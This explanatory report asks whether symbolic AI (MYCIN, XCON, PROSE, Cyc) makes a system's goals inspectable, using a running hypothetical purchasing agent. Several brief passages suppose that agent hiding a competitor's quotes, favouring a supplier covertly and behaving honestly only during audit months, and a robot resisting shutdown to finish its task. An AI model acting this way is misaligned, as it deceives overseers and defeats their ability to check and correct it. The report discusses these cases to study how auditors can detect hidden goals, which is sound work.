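# Does explicit symbolic knowledge representation make AI intentions inspectable?

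## What would it mean to inspect an AI system's intentions?

In explicit symbolic knowledge representation, an AI system stores knowledge as separate statements, rules or labelled links, which a program manipulates according to their form. This approach dominated AI research for the field's first few decades and survives in expert systems (programs that give specialist advice by applying the rules of human experts), large knowledge bases and knowledge graphs. Neural networks, which now do most of what people call AI, store what they have learned as long lists of numbers. These lists can run to billions of entries, and a person can't read them in the ordinary sense, as they could read a rule base.

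Many people have concluded from this contrast that if a system's knowledge is in readable form, an overseer can check what the system is trying to do. For that to work, a person must be able to read the system's parts, and reading them must reveal its goals. It is easy to argue for the first condition and then assume the second.

### One piece of knowledge, three ways of storing it

Colin's mother is Victoria, and Victoria's husband is James. In a conventional family that makes James Colin's father. A production rule, meaning an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the current facts, captures the general pattern:

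`IF x has-mother y AND y has-husband z THEN x has-father z`

A knowledge graph holds the particular facts, as entities joined by labelled links:

`Colin → has-mother → Victoria`
`Victoria → has-husband → James`
`Colin → has-father → James`

Anyone who reads English can follow both and find faults in them. For example, a reader can see why the rule would give the wrong father if Victoria remarried.

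The family comes from Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), which describes training a small neural network on facts of this kind. Two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, yielded 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them. The input was a person and a relationship (Colin, has-aunt), and the correct output was whoever completed the fact. After 1,500 passes, the network got all 100 right. It also got all four of the held-back facts right in one run, and three of them in another.

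The fact that James is Colin's father has no particular location in this network. The network has 24 input units for people, 12 for relationships, three layers in between and 24 outputs. If each layer connects fully to the next, there are 576 weights, and a single weight can contribute to many facts at once.

Still, Hinton did learn something by plotting the weights leading into each of the six units just behind the inputs for people. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The training facts mentioned none of these categories. No unit tracked a person's sex, which was unnecessary because the relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer.

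Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people who study neural networks know every weight exactly and can repeat any calculation or alter any number in it. Even with this access, they do not understand the system. The advantage of rules and graphs over weights is that they are made of named units that a person can grasp. It is unclear whether this helps anyone find a system's goals, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as a goal.

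### Intentions, hidden goals and habits

An intention, here, is a goal that a system is committed to and chooses its actions to achieve. Intending differs from wanting. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, gives the example of people who exercise without wanting to. An agent with an intention has to find a way to achieve it and keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, but it need not intend every side effect it expects. A hidden goal is one that steers a system's behaviour but has not been disclosed to its users and overseers.

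Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent, a program that collects quotes from suppliers and places orders, and has instructed it to buy at the lowest price. Over a year, the agent places a growing share of its orders with supplier B, including some for which supplier A was cheaper. Does the agent have the goal of enriching B?

A purchasing system that regularly orders from supplier B may be doing so intentionally, or it may be leaving B's delivery charge out of the bill. The order book would look the same in either case. Many things behave regularly in ways that serve some end without having goals. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, gives the example of a toaster. Its purpose exists in the designer's mind but is not represented inside the toaster, so a cloth put in it may catch fire.

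Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test that can separate a goal from a by-product. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Promise Bob the money anyway and he no longer wants the fire, so the money was what he was after. Guarantee that the car will be wrecked anyway and he still wants the fire, so the car was a side effect. (Designers of BDI agents, programs with separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions, usually take intention as a primitive instead, as Ward and colleagues note.)

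We can apply this test to the purchasing agent by supposing that B buys A, so that B profits whichever firm gets the order. The agent must be told about the purchase, because on Ward and colleagues' account intention depends on what the agent believes. An agent that aimed at B's profit would then no longer have that reason to pay B's higher price, while an agent that leaves out the delivery charge would keep ordering from B.

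The definition also covers the means to a goal. If a robot sets out to fetch coffee and has to resist being switched off to do so, it intends to resist as well as to fetch the coffee. Likewise, if a purchasing agent aims for B to profit and can achieve this only by keeping A's quotes out of the monthly summary, it also intends to conceal them.

This test is good in theory but harder to run, because Ward and colleagues' proof that behaviour reveals what an agent subjectively intends assumes that the agent adapts optimally when circumstances change. That is a strong assumption to make about purchasing software.

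Real behaviour tends to be harder to interpret. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model steer through small mazes to a goal square. In some mazes, a key opened a door that blocked the way. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. The agent may have a goal of having keys, or a habit left over from text in which keys matter, and either could produce much the same behaviour. Giving the agent a key at the start, in the spirit of Ward and colleagues, would help distinguish the two. If its goal is to have one key, it should lose interest in the key in the maze,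 whereas a habit should persist.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that there is a more fundamental problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a better or worse fit between a formal model and the system it describes. One behavioural definition counts an agent as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts what it does. They apply this to an imagined mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so aimless wandering and searching for cheese look alike. Even with cheese in the maze, it is unclear whether the mouse is after that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger.

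An auditor can accept much of this. The company needs to know whether something other than price influences the purchasing agent's orders, and roughly what. It does not need a single correct description of whether the agent favours B, firms in B's town, or whoever answers e-mail fastest. But Rajcic and Søgaard do weaken the idea that a goal is a component inside the machine that an inspector could find by looking in the right place.

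The strongest reason for looking inside anyway is that a system with bad goals can behave well when good behaviour serves those goals. Arghal and colleagues give this as one reason not to rely on behaviour alone. If the purchasing agent can work out that auditors sample the orders every March, it can buy honestly only in that month.

### Four conditions

In this report, a system is inspectable if it is readable, grounded, complete and tractable. This is a working definition, and the field has no standard one. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers often call models interpretable without defining the term.

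A representation is *readable* if a person can understand each piece of it by itself. The purchasing agent's representation is not readable if the rule that selects B has the condition "factor 7 above 0.31" and no one remembers what factor 7 stands for.

A representation is *grounded* if each symbol stands for what its name suggests. Suppose the agent's rule is "order from the supplier with the lowest total price", but the figure it uses for supplier B's "total price" leaves out the delivery charge. Someone reading the rule would understand it easily but wrongly believe that the agent compares the suppliers' full prices.

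It is *complete* if everything that drives the behaviour is in the readable part. It would be incomplete if, for example, a forgotten script deleted any quote that arrived after noon, when A sends its quotes. The rules would still pick the lowest price, but only from the remaining quotes.

It is also *tractable* if people can work out in practice what all the parts do together. A purchasing system might have 3,000 rules. One ranks suppliers with a record of past deliveries higher. Another skips the price comparison for urgent orders, and a third, written by a different person in a different year, marks an order as urgent whenever stock falls below a week's supply. Each rule is sensible, but together they can send nearly all orders to supplier B once B has won a few early ones, and an auditor who checks the rules one at a time will find nothing to object to.

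Tractability depends on which consequences one wants to work out. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because they were not world champions themselves and a program limited to moves they could have chosen would not have beaten one. Yet they had good grounds for confidence that its moves would steer the game towards a win. Likewise, an auditor of the purchasing agent has to work out only whether the pieces, taken together, push orders towards B, and does not have to forecast every order.

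Two of the four conditions have close relatives in Lipton, who divides transparency by what exactly a person understands. A model has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation admits an intuitive explanation, which is near enough to readable. It has *simulatability* if a person can take in the whole model at once, stepping through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. That is stricter than tractable, since an auditor may use software to work out what a set of rules implies. (Lipton also has *algorithmic transparency*, which concerns the training procedure: whether one can prove, say, that training will settle on a unique solution.)

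A model made of readable parts can still be too large for anyone to understand as a whole. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that the path for any one case can be short even when the tree is enormous. An auditor could therefore follow one purchase through a dozen questions in a minute and learn exactly why that order went to B, but still know very little about the other ten thousand orders.

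Lipton also partly addresses grounding. Decomposability requires inputs that make sense individually, and he warns that even sensible-looking parameters are fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. His scheme has no counterpart to completeness. He mainly discusses models that learn to make predictions from labelled examples, where the model is the whole object of study. A purchasing agent also has scripts, databases and settings around the model, and any of these can determine what the agent does.

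### The claim in its proponents' words

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue for readable systems by imagining a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The bank has deliberately withheld applicants' race from the algorithm, but approvals for black applicants keep falling. In a test with ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, the bank may find it nearly impossible to learn why. They write that a learner based on decision trees or Bayesian networks (graphs of variables with probabilities attached) is "much more transparent to programmer inspection", so an auditor might discover that it uses address information that picks out people who were born or once lived in poor areas.

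The bank story is persuasive, but the auditor in it finds only that an input affected the algorithm's output in a way nobody intended. The algorithm need not have a goal for that to happen. The chapter sets a different requirement for artificial general intelligence, a system that can act across many domains. Nobody can check such a system's behaviour in every situation, so people must verify "what the system is trying to do". Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that inspecting its design might show that it was searching for ethical solutions, but they do not suggest in that passage that decision trees, or any other particular form of representation, would make the search visible. Their comparison with neural networks is part of the bank story.

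Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises what he calls a common view about logic more broadly: "Logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical methods", though statistical methods are more widely used. The view was already old, and Muehlhauser quotes Margaret Boden, who in 1977 wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that humans would keep control. Julia Galliers made an argument more relevant to intentions in 1988. She argued that writing down agents' properties as logical axioms leaves those properties, and the inferences from them, open to examination, whereas in ordinary code they are often implicit in the system as a whole.

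Logic has an advantage in that it lends itself to proofs from a program's structure, which can cover every possible input, while testing from outside covers only a small fraction. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Transparency in safety-critical systems* illustrated this with quicksort, a standard sorting method. It looks fast when run on a thousand long random lists, but certain rare lists make it extremely slow, and an attacker who has studied the code can construct one. For the purchasing agent, one might prove that it never pays more than the lowest total price on file, for any set of quotes. The proof would be valid, but it would not reveal that B's delivery charge was missing. Another commenter in the same thread distrusted names altogether, because reviewers test a function less once its name has shown them what it was originally for. John Wentworth later made labels central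 to an argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*.

Muehlhauser described the common view to raise doubts about it. He noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept need not be any more transparent than a large neural network. Some of the apparent transparency might come from the interface people use to inspect a system rather than from the system itself. And while 200 logical rules may well be easier to understand than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, he thought it much less clear which would be easier to understand with 100,000 of each.

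## Did the rules of expert systems stay understandable?

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify bacteria that might be causing a patient's infection and recommend antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred production rules, which the researchers wrote with physicians. The researchers expected doctors to be more willing to accept advice from a program that could explain itself, so they gave it commands that let users question its reasoning.

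### Asking MYCIN why

In a consultation, MYCIN printed questions about the patient and the doctor typed answers. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), reproduces a session about a meningitis patient, J. Smith. The program's 23rd question is whether Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone whose defences against infection are weakened. The user types WHY three times, and each reply moves one step further up a chain of goals:

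1. The program wants to know whether Smith is immunosuppressed. By Rule 343, a patient who isn't a compromised host definitely isn't.
2. It wants to know that in order to find out whether Smith has received corticosteroids. By Rule 395, a patient who isn't immunosuppressed definitely hasn't.
3. It wants to know about the steroids in order to find out which organisms are causing the infection, and here it cites Rule 543.

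Rule 543, slightly reworded, runs:

`IF the infection is meningitis`
`AND the evidence is only circumstantial`
`AND the infection is bacterial`
`AND the patient is receiving corticosteroids`
`THEN suspect E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2) or Pseudomonas`

The numbers give the strength of the evidence. MYCIN also lists the first three conditions as already established, so only the condition about steroids is unresolved.

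The user answers no to question 23. After the consultation, the user asks how MYCIN concluded that Smith had not received steroids, and it cites Rule 395 and question 23. A doctor reading that reply could notice that MYCIN never asked about steroids and ruled them out because of one "no" to a much vaguer question. If Smith was taking steroids, the doctor would know which answer to change.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. As it ran, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals and recorded for each one whether it had asked the user or tried rules, and which rules had failed on which condition. The WHY command moved up this tree and HOW moved down it, though HOW sometimes replied only that the user had supplied the fact. Rule writers composed every rule from 60 building blocks, each with a matching English phrase with blanks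 to fill in. The explanation was therefore a translation of the rule that MYCIN had run, which is much better than a separately written account. The exception was the interpreter, the part of the program that selects and applies rules. The explanation routines didn't read its code. Programmers had written their own understanding of it into those routines, so if someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the explanations would have been wrong.

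Users could inspect MYCIN's goals, because the program stored them explicitly and could show which one was behind each question it asked. But these were goals in a narrow sense, such as finding out which organism was causing the meningitis. In response to WHY, MYCIN could report only which rule mentioned the item it had asked about and what that rule drew a conclusion about. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer any other kind of "why" question.

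### What the rules left out

Clancey encountered the other kinds when he reused the rules to teach medical students in a tutoring program named GUIDON. If the rules contained what the experts knew, students should have been able to learn from them. He expected the work to be routine engineering and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations helped a student. The rules did not include the reasons they were correct, which he calls their justification, or the strategy, which is the plan for ordering the questions.

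One of MYCIN's rules stops it from prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who knows that the drug endangers only the teeth can decide to break the rule when the infection may kill the child. Someone who has only the rule can't make that judgement, and neither could MYCIN. In terms of the four conditions, the rule is readable, but a reader can't work out its purpose from it.

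When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey doesn't think the experts had simply skipped steps. For many rules, nobody may have had a complete justification to write down.

The missing strategy is harder to notice, because the rules look complete without it. Rule 535 links alcoholism to particular bacteria if five conditions hold: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the last is evidence for the bacteria. The first three set the context, and their order also controls which goals MYCIN pursues first. Clancey calls the age condition a screening clause. It keeps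 MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, on the assumption that children aren't. All five conditions look the same in the rule, so a reader could easily conclude that being an adult is part of the evidence for the bacteria. When Clancey removed the context and screening clauses from MYCIN's rules, the vast majority had one condition left.

The order of the rules could also mislead readers. MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 has a lower number than Rule 543, and the rules were numbered in the order people entered them. But the author of a rule chose the order of the conditions within it, and that order often reflected a plan. Clancey charted how the rules called on one another and worked out that MYCIN first determined whether there was an infection, then what kind, then whether it was bacterial, and only then which bacteria to treat. The plan was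 not explicit in any rule, so someone reading the rules could miss it and mistake the order in which they were entered for MYCIN's strategy.

An auditor could make the same mistake with the purchasing agent. Suppose it always considers supplier B first. The rules would look the same whether the reason was favouritism or that B was the first supplier someone typed in.

Some of the symbols had also shifted in meaning. MYCIN's developers used "significance" for evidence that the patient had an infection, and later also for cultures free of contamination, a change Clancey calls "concept broadening." The program still performed correctly because each new rule only had to change the right quantity in the right direction, but the rules became vaguer. The rule base also doesn't include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium.

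This evidence suggests that readable rules don't explain themselves, but it isn't a reason to avoid them. Clancey found these gaps by reading the rules, and in a postscript he credits the explicit format with letting people examine and improve the medical knowledge.

### Putting the reasons back

To remedy this, Clancey rebuilt the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which separated the kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules had mixed together. It stored the links between findings and diseases separately. A labelled hierarchy recorded how diseases were classified and which causes were common or unusual. The diagnostic strategy became a set of general rules that named no disease. One of these rules is to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the label "unusual causes", finds three groups of bacteria, and investigates them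 in turn. NEOMYCIN can therefore explain a question by citing a step in its diagnostic plan, whereas MYCIN could only cite a rule.

Taking the old rules apart required many hours of consultation with the people who had written them, which an organisation can do only while those people are still around and still remember. Even then, part of the strategy remained hidden, now in the order of NEOMYCIN's general rules. This order favoured closely related diseases over more specific ones, but nothing in the system stated that preference. Clancey left some other rules in arbitrary order because he had no theory of how to rank them.

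None of the systems he compared stored the medical facts that justified their rules, either. To supply these, he demonstrated a separate program that restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know that the bacteria normally live in the throat and travel through the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

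In *XPLAIN* (1983), William Swartout worked with a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a poisonous one. The usual way to explain such a program was to translate its code into English, which showed what the program did but not why this was sensible. The programmer had used those reasons to write the code but left them out of it. Swartout therefore had software write the advisor. His automatic programmer refined an abstract goal step by step into working code, using a store of medical facts and a store of general treatment principles, such as lowering the dose when something else about the patient adds to the drug's danger. The system recorded the whole derivation, so it could trace a question about the patient's calcium level back to the principle and the fact that had produced it. Swartout and his colleagues later extended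 the approach in Explainable Expert Systems.

This method makes it hard to add the reasons as an afterthought, because the code is derived from them. But someone has to state the principles precisely enough for a machine to derive a program from them, which takes much more work than writing the rules, and anyone who patches the finished code by hand breaks the link between the code and its recorded reasons. The justifications also contain only the facts and principles that people typed in, so they leave out any reason the developers had for including a principle.

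In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, published ten years after his original article, Clancey (1993) still thought he had been right to separate strategy, structure and justification. But he no longer believed that a rule has one objective justification that a careful engineer could write down. People can offer any number of reasons for or against a rule, and which reasons matter depends on the circumstances. He thought it would be more useful to record what had gone wrong when people used the previous version. He had once hoped that a principled design would prevent concept broadening, but he now saw it as a normal part of revising any representation.

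He had also noticed that making things explicit can make a program worse. NEOMYCIN had a rule to ask general questions before specific ones. Its designers could have spelled out when this is a good idea, for example when the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. But then the program would need information about how rare every finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry that day, and it would no longer use the rule in situations nobody had thought to list.

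His most radical conclusion was that the transparency of a "glass box" design is a relation between the design and the practices of a community, not a property of the design itself. As a young researcher he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. This goes a little far if it suggests that a stranger can read nothing off the rules, since strangers could follow the chain from question 23 to Rule 543. But much of what made MYCIN's rules intelligible was in the heads of the people who had worked on them, which is a problem for auditors, who are usually outsiders.

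### From 250 rules to 6,200

MYCIN was small enough for one determined person to study the whole rule set. R1, later renamed XCON, is the standard example of a rule base that grew too large for that. Digital Equipment Corporation used it to configure its VAX computers. Given a customer's order, R1 added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the components, typically about 90, fitted together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version and described its early history in *The Formative Years* (1981). The last figure in this table comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

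| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | A prototype configures simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Experts have corrected its mistakes on harder orders |
| June 1980 | about 500 | McDermott's group has rewritten it |
| December 1980 | about 850 | It has new abilities and many fixes |
| 1987 | 6,200 | It has been growing for seven years |

The fall to 500 rules is the most informative line. McDermott had added rules whenever an expert spotted a mistake, and after a few months the program had many special rules where one general rule would do. The group dropped about 100 other rules, which tested whether a goal had been achieved, because R1 didn't need them, and a new version of the programming language made about 50 more unnecessary. But the group eliminated about 150 more just by removing duplication and finding simpler ways of doing things.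 The rewrite took four person-months, which surprised McDermott. He concluded that adding rules piecemeal tends to make the knowledge "convoluted" and harder for its maintainers to understand, and that R1 would probably need rewriting again.

Digital tested R1 by having six experts check its diagrams for 50 real orders, rather than relying on reading its rules. The experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest, and they found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Checking the output was probably sensible, but it left one large misunderstanding about what R1 should do. In July 1980, after R1 had been in regular use for six months, a manager at one of the plants complained that it kept adding missing parts to incomplete orders. The plant's practice was to assemble what it could while asking the customer about the rest, so it couldn't use R1's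 diagrams for about a fifth of its orders. McDermott, who designed R1, was shocked, because adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building it.

The rules became hard to change largely because of how the program selected which one to run. R1's language, OPS, checked every rule against the current facts on every cycle, and often several matched. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched and some others besides, OPS ran the more specific rule, and R1 relied heavily on this. It made exceptions convenient to handle, because a programmer could write a longer rule and leave the general one alone. McDermott reports that R1 gained two major abilities nobody had planned for, with virtually no change to the existing rules.

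But it also means that a condition both limits when a rule applies and raises its priority over other rules. Suppose one rule puts a disk drive in the first free cabinet, and someone adds another that puts a disk drive in the second cabinet if the order includes a tape unit. On orders with tape units, the new rule now runs first. The old rule's wording hasn't changed, but someone who reads only that rule will be wrong about where the drive goes. To know what any rule does, a reader has to know which others can match at the same time, which is difficult in a system with thousands of rules.

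Some of what R1's rules contained was for controlling the order of the program's subtasks, not for describing computers. McDermott prints a rule with eight conditions, most of them about where a terminal interface might go. The first condition checks which subtask the program is on, and the rule's only action is to switch to a different subtask. The University of Texas' *OPS-5 Rules*, a teaching page, shows a made-up rule in the same style that chooses a power supply, with one condition about current and another about space. Much of the rest of the rule checks that a certain goal is active, deletes it and creates the next one, which the page describes as typical.

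R1 also became harder to understand as it gained new abilities. To handle special requirements from particular customers, McDermott's group wrote about 100 separate rules and left the main configuration rules almost untouched. When one of the separate rules applied, it changed the facts in the program's memory so that the main rules would then do what the customer wanted. This made the program easier to extend, but someone could read and understand all the main rules and still not know why R1 had configured a particular computer as it did.

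Programmers of large rule-based systems generally had the same troubles as Digital, according to Sanborn (1987) in *A Modifiable Approach To Expert Systems Development*. Rules fire when they shouldn't, the order of execution is unpredictable or wrong, and changes are hard to make. Sanborn attributes all of these problems to the way programs control which rule runs.

By 1987, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year. Soloway and colleagues report that it still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call its maintenance a "nightmare" in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*. Their diagnosis resembles Clancey's: people found the rules hard to understand and modify because the rules didn't specify what function each performed. XCON's correct output was therefore little evidence that anyone understood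 its rules.

Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, whose name stood for "R1's implicit made explicit". Programmers assigned each RIME rule to a part of the task and a role within it. Some rules proposed next steps, some eliminated the weaker proposals, and others carried out the step that remained. In OPS, the choice between two actions could depend on which rule happened to match more facts, but RIME had separate rules for making that choice, which a maintainer could find and read. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier this would make maintenance, but Digital was still writing the new version at the time, and Bachant had helped to develop RIME. Their paper is therefore better evidence of how serious the maintenance problems had become than of how well RIME solved them over the years.

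### A language with less in it

AT&T faced much the same problem as Digital. It sold telephone switching and transmission equipment with many options, and for some products the product knowledge changed at a rate approaching XCON's 40–50% a year. Developers wrote the product knowledge for its configuration system, PROSE, in C-Classic, a language for defining kinds of objects and the limits on their properties, rather than in production rules like R1's. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that product experts could read the knowledge written in C-Classic.

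C-Classic can't express "not" or a true "or". Its designers chose its few operators partly so that a computer could always work out in reasonable time whether one description falls under another. Developers could attach simple rules to a description. For example, one type of equipment shelf has seven slots, which signal-carrying circuit packs share with monitoring packs, so a rule limits the number of signal packs to seven minus the number of monitoring packs. An engineer who knows the shelf can check this rule at a glance.

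According to Wright and colleagues, experts from a variety of engineering and business backgrounds could easily understand the knowledge with a little help from someone who knew the language. A product expert usually joined the developers' code inspections and often cleared up misunderstandings about the product. When someone loaded a knowledge base, C-Classic compared each description with all the others and flagged inconsistencies, which the developers likened to a compiler catching errors. The developers made sweeping changes to their first product by editing only the knowledge base, and the pricing, engineering and customer-service programs all reflected the changes.

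This is the most encouraging case so far, and it suggests that XCON's fate wasn't inevitable. It is less clear how much the language contributed. The developers were reporting on their own product, which they called only "moderately sized", and they ran no controlled test of how many faults the experts caught. AT&T's experts were also already writing "compatibility rules" in their own notation, which the developers represented directly. This fits well with Clancey's later view, since the system was transparent to people who already thought in its terms. Even so, the experts couldn't yet update the knowledge without a programmer.

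The paper's most telling detail about intentions is that the knowledge base made up 15% of the code in PROSE's first configurator. The rest was conventional software, including the search that produced price quotes. This search looked for configurations with one cabinet first, then two, and so on, since the number of cabinets largely determined the cost. So the experts could read what made a configuration valid, but the preference for cheap configurations was in the other 85%. Any programmer could have found that preference, but if someone had changed the search to favour expensive equipment, the product experts could not have detected the change by inspecting the knowledge base.

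The rules could also omit the reasons behind them, as the tetracycline rule did. Some of AT&T's compatibility rules followed from the physical structure of the equipment, while others reflected the marketing department's wishes or kept manufacturing costs down. Developers could attach an English comment to a rule, but that helps only if the comment gives the real reason.

### Letting software look for the faults

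When a rule base is too large for people to check by reading, a program can search it for anomalies. *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (Preece and Shinghal, 1994) defines four kinds. A rule is redundant if removing it would never change a conclusion. Rules are ambivalent if some legitimate input leads them to contradictory conclusions, such as that a patient is both male and pregnant. A rule base is circular if it contains a conclusion that depends on itself, and deficient if it produces no conclusion for some legitimate input.

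COVER's developers ran the checker on five real rule bases. These diagnosed faults for NASA and for Bell Canada, selected products for a manufacturer, diagnosed neurological patients and planned health care for Britain's health service. Three were in operational use. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet's *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* reports that, in this earlier work, COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in every system it was applied to. The faults had remained even though the rules were readable.

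Counts of anomalies need careful interpretation, though, because an anomaly may not be an error. If two rules are identical, one may be a harmless duplicate, or it may be a miswritten version of a different rule. A circular chain of rules may do no harm if the interpreter is built to escape from loops. Someone who knows the subject has to examine each reported anomaly and decide whether it is an error.

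How long checking takes depends on how far apart the conflicting rules are. Looking for conditions that nothing can ever satisfy takes time roughly in proportion to the number of rules, and comparing every rule with every other takes time in proportion to the square of that number. But a contradiction may appear only at the end of two long chains of rules, and a checker has to follow the chains to find it. Preece and Shinghal put the number of paths at *b* to the power *d*, where *b* is the average number of conditions in a rule and *d* is the average length of a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of four rules give 81 paths and chains of eight give 6,561. In practice this was often manageable. COVER finished checking the health-planning system in minutes at most, but it took hours on Bell Canada's, where the simpler checks had taken seconds or minutes.

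Different checkers also catch different faults. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet took a system of 207 rules that monitored satellite batteries and made three faulty versions of it, each with about 25 plausible mistakes. They tried a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a tool that ran test cases, and each caught faults that the others missed.

These tools wouldn't have made the rules of MYCIN or XCON understandable. Preece and Shinghal's methods don't cover rules with numerical strengths of evidence, which MYCIN's had. They also treat rules as logical statements and ignore the order in which a program runs them, though much of what readers couldn't see in both systems lay in that order. And because the methods look for logical faults, a checker could pass the purchasing agent's three rules on past deliveries, urgent orders and low stock. Those rules don't contradict or duplicate one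 another, but together they can send nearly everything to supplier B.

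## Did large knowledge bases and knowledge graphs stay understandable?

MYCIN and XCON each dealt with one narrow subject. Other projects tried to record far more: everyday common sense, the vocabulary of clinical medicine or, in Wikidata's case, facts about almost anything. These projects differ widely in who writes the statements and how strictly the software interprets them, so they didn't all lose the same things as they grew.

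### Cyc

Doug Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing it down in formal logic. After four decades and 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc held tens of millions of hand-written statements, most of them rules of thumb, according to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). To find these, staff at Cycorp, the company that builds Cyc, read random pieces of text and asked what the writer had assumed readers would know. For example, a writer who says that someone led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" assumes readers know that the head is the horse's, because barns don't have heads. Staff then made each statement as general as they could while keeping it true by default, in this case "animals have heads".

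Lenat and Marcus give an example of how Cyc reasons. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc assumes that the answer is no and looks for a contradiction, using rules such as these:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
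- When something makes you happy, you smile.

Cyc derives the contradiction in about half a dozen steps, and those steps are the answer to "why?". It can print them in stilted but readable English and give the source of every fact and rule. A reader who thinks that some happy parents cry instead can see which rule to dispute. This ability to show its reasoning is central to Lenat and Marcus's case for Cyc. They argue that language models can't soundly explain how they reached a conclusion or what knowledge it rests on, and that this rules them out for uses such as medical decisions.

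AT&T had chosen a limited language for PROSE to keep reasoning fast. Cycorp instead adopted CycL, a logic that can express nearly anything people say to each other, including statements about what one government wants another to worry about. A general-purpose program for drawing conclusions in such a logic is far too slow, so Cycorp found ways to work around this.

Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts, about 10,000 of which have names. Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one, and Cyc can include both statements without contradiction. When a new statement seems to conflict with an old one, a tool alerts the person entering it, who usually works out which context each belongs to. Statements are shorter because they don't have to repeat the assumptions of their context. But a reader has to know those assumptions, and each context also inherits whatever holds in the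 more general contexts above it. The context for Canadian professional hockey has at least five such contexts above it.

The other was to write special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. One balances chemical equations. Another answers questions like "Is Austin in the Milky Way?" from a table worked out in advance, so it doesn't have to follow dozens of links from city to galaxy. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, and some keep their own copies of the knowledge in a different form. A general theorem prover was meant to be the last resort, but Lenat admits in a footnote that his team had switched it off about ten years earlier because it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

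Cyc's readable statements determine what it ought to conclude, but its actual conclusions also depend on 1,100 pieces of code and a time limit. An auditor can check the trace of any answer Cyc gives. It is much harder to learn from the statements why Cyc failed to reach an answer that follows from them. Surveying what it might conclude in future is also much harder, because a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions.

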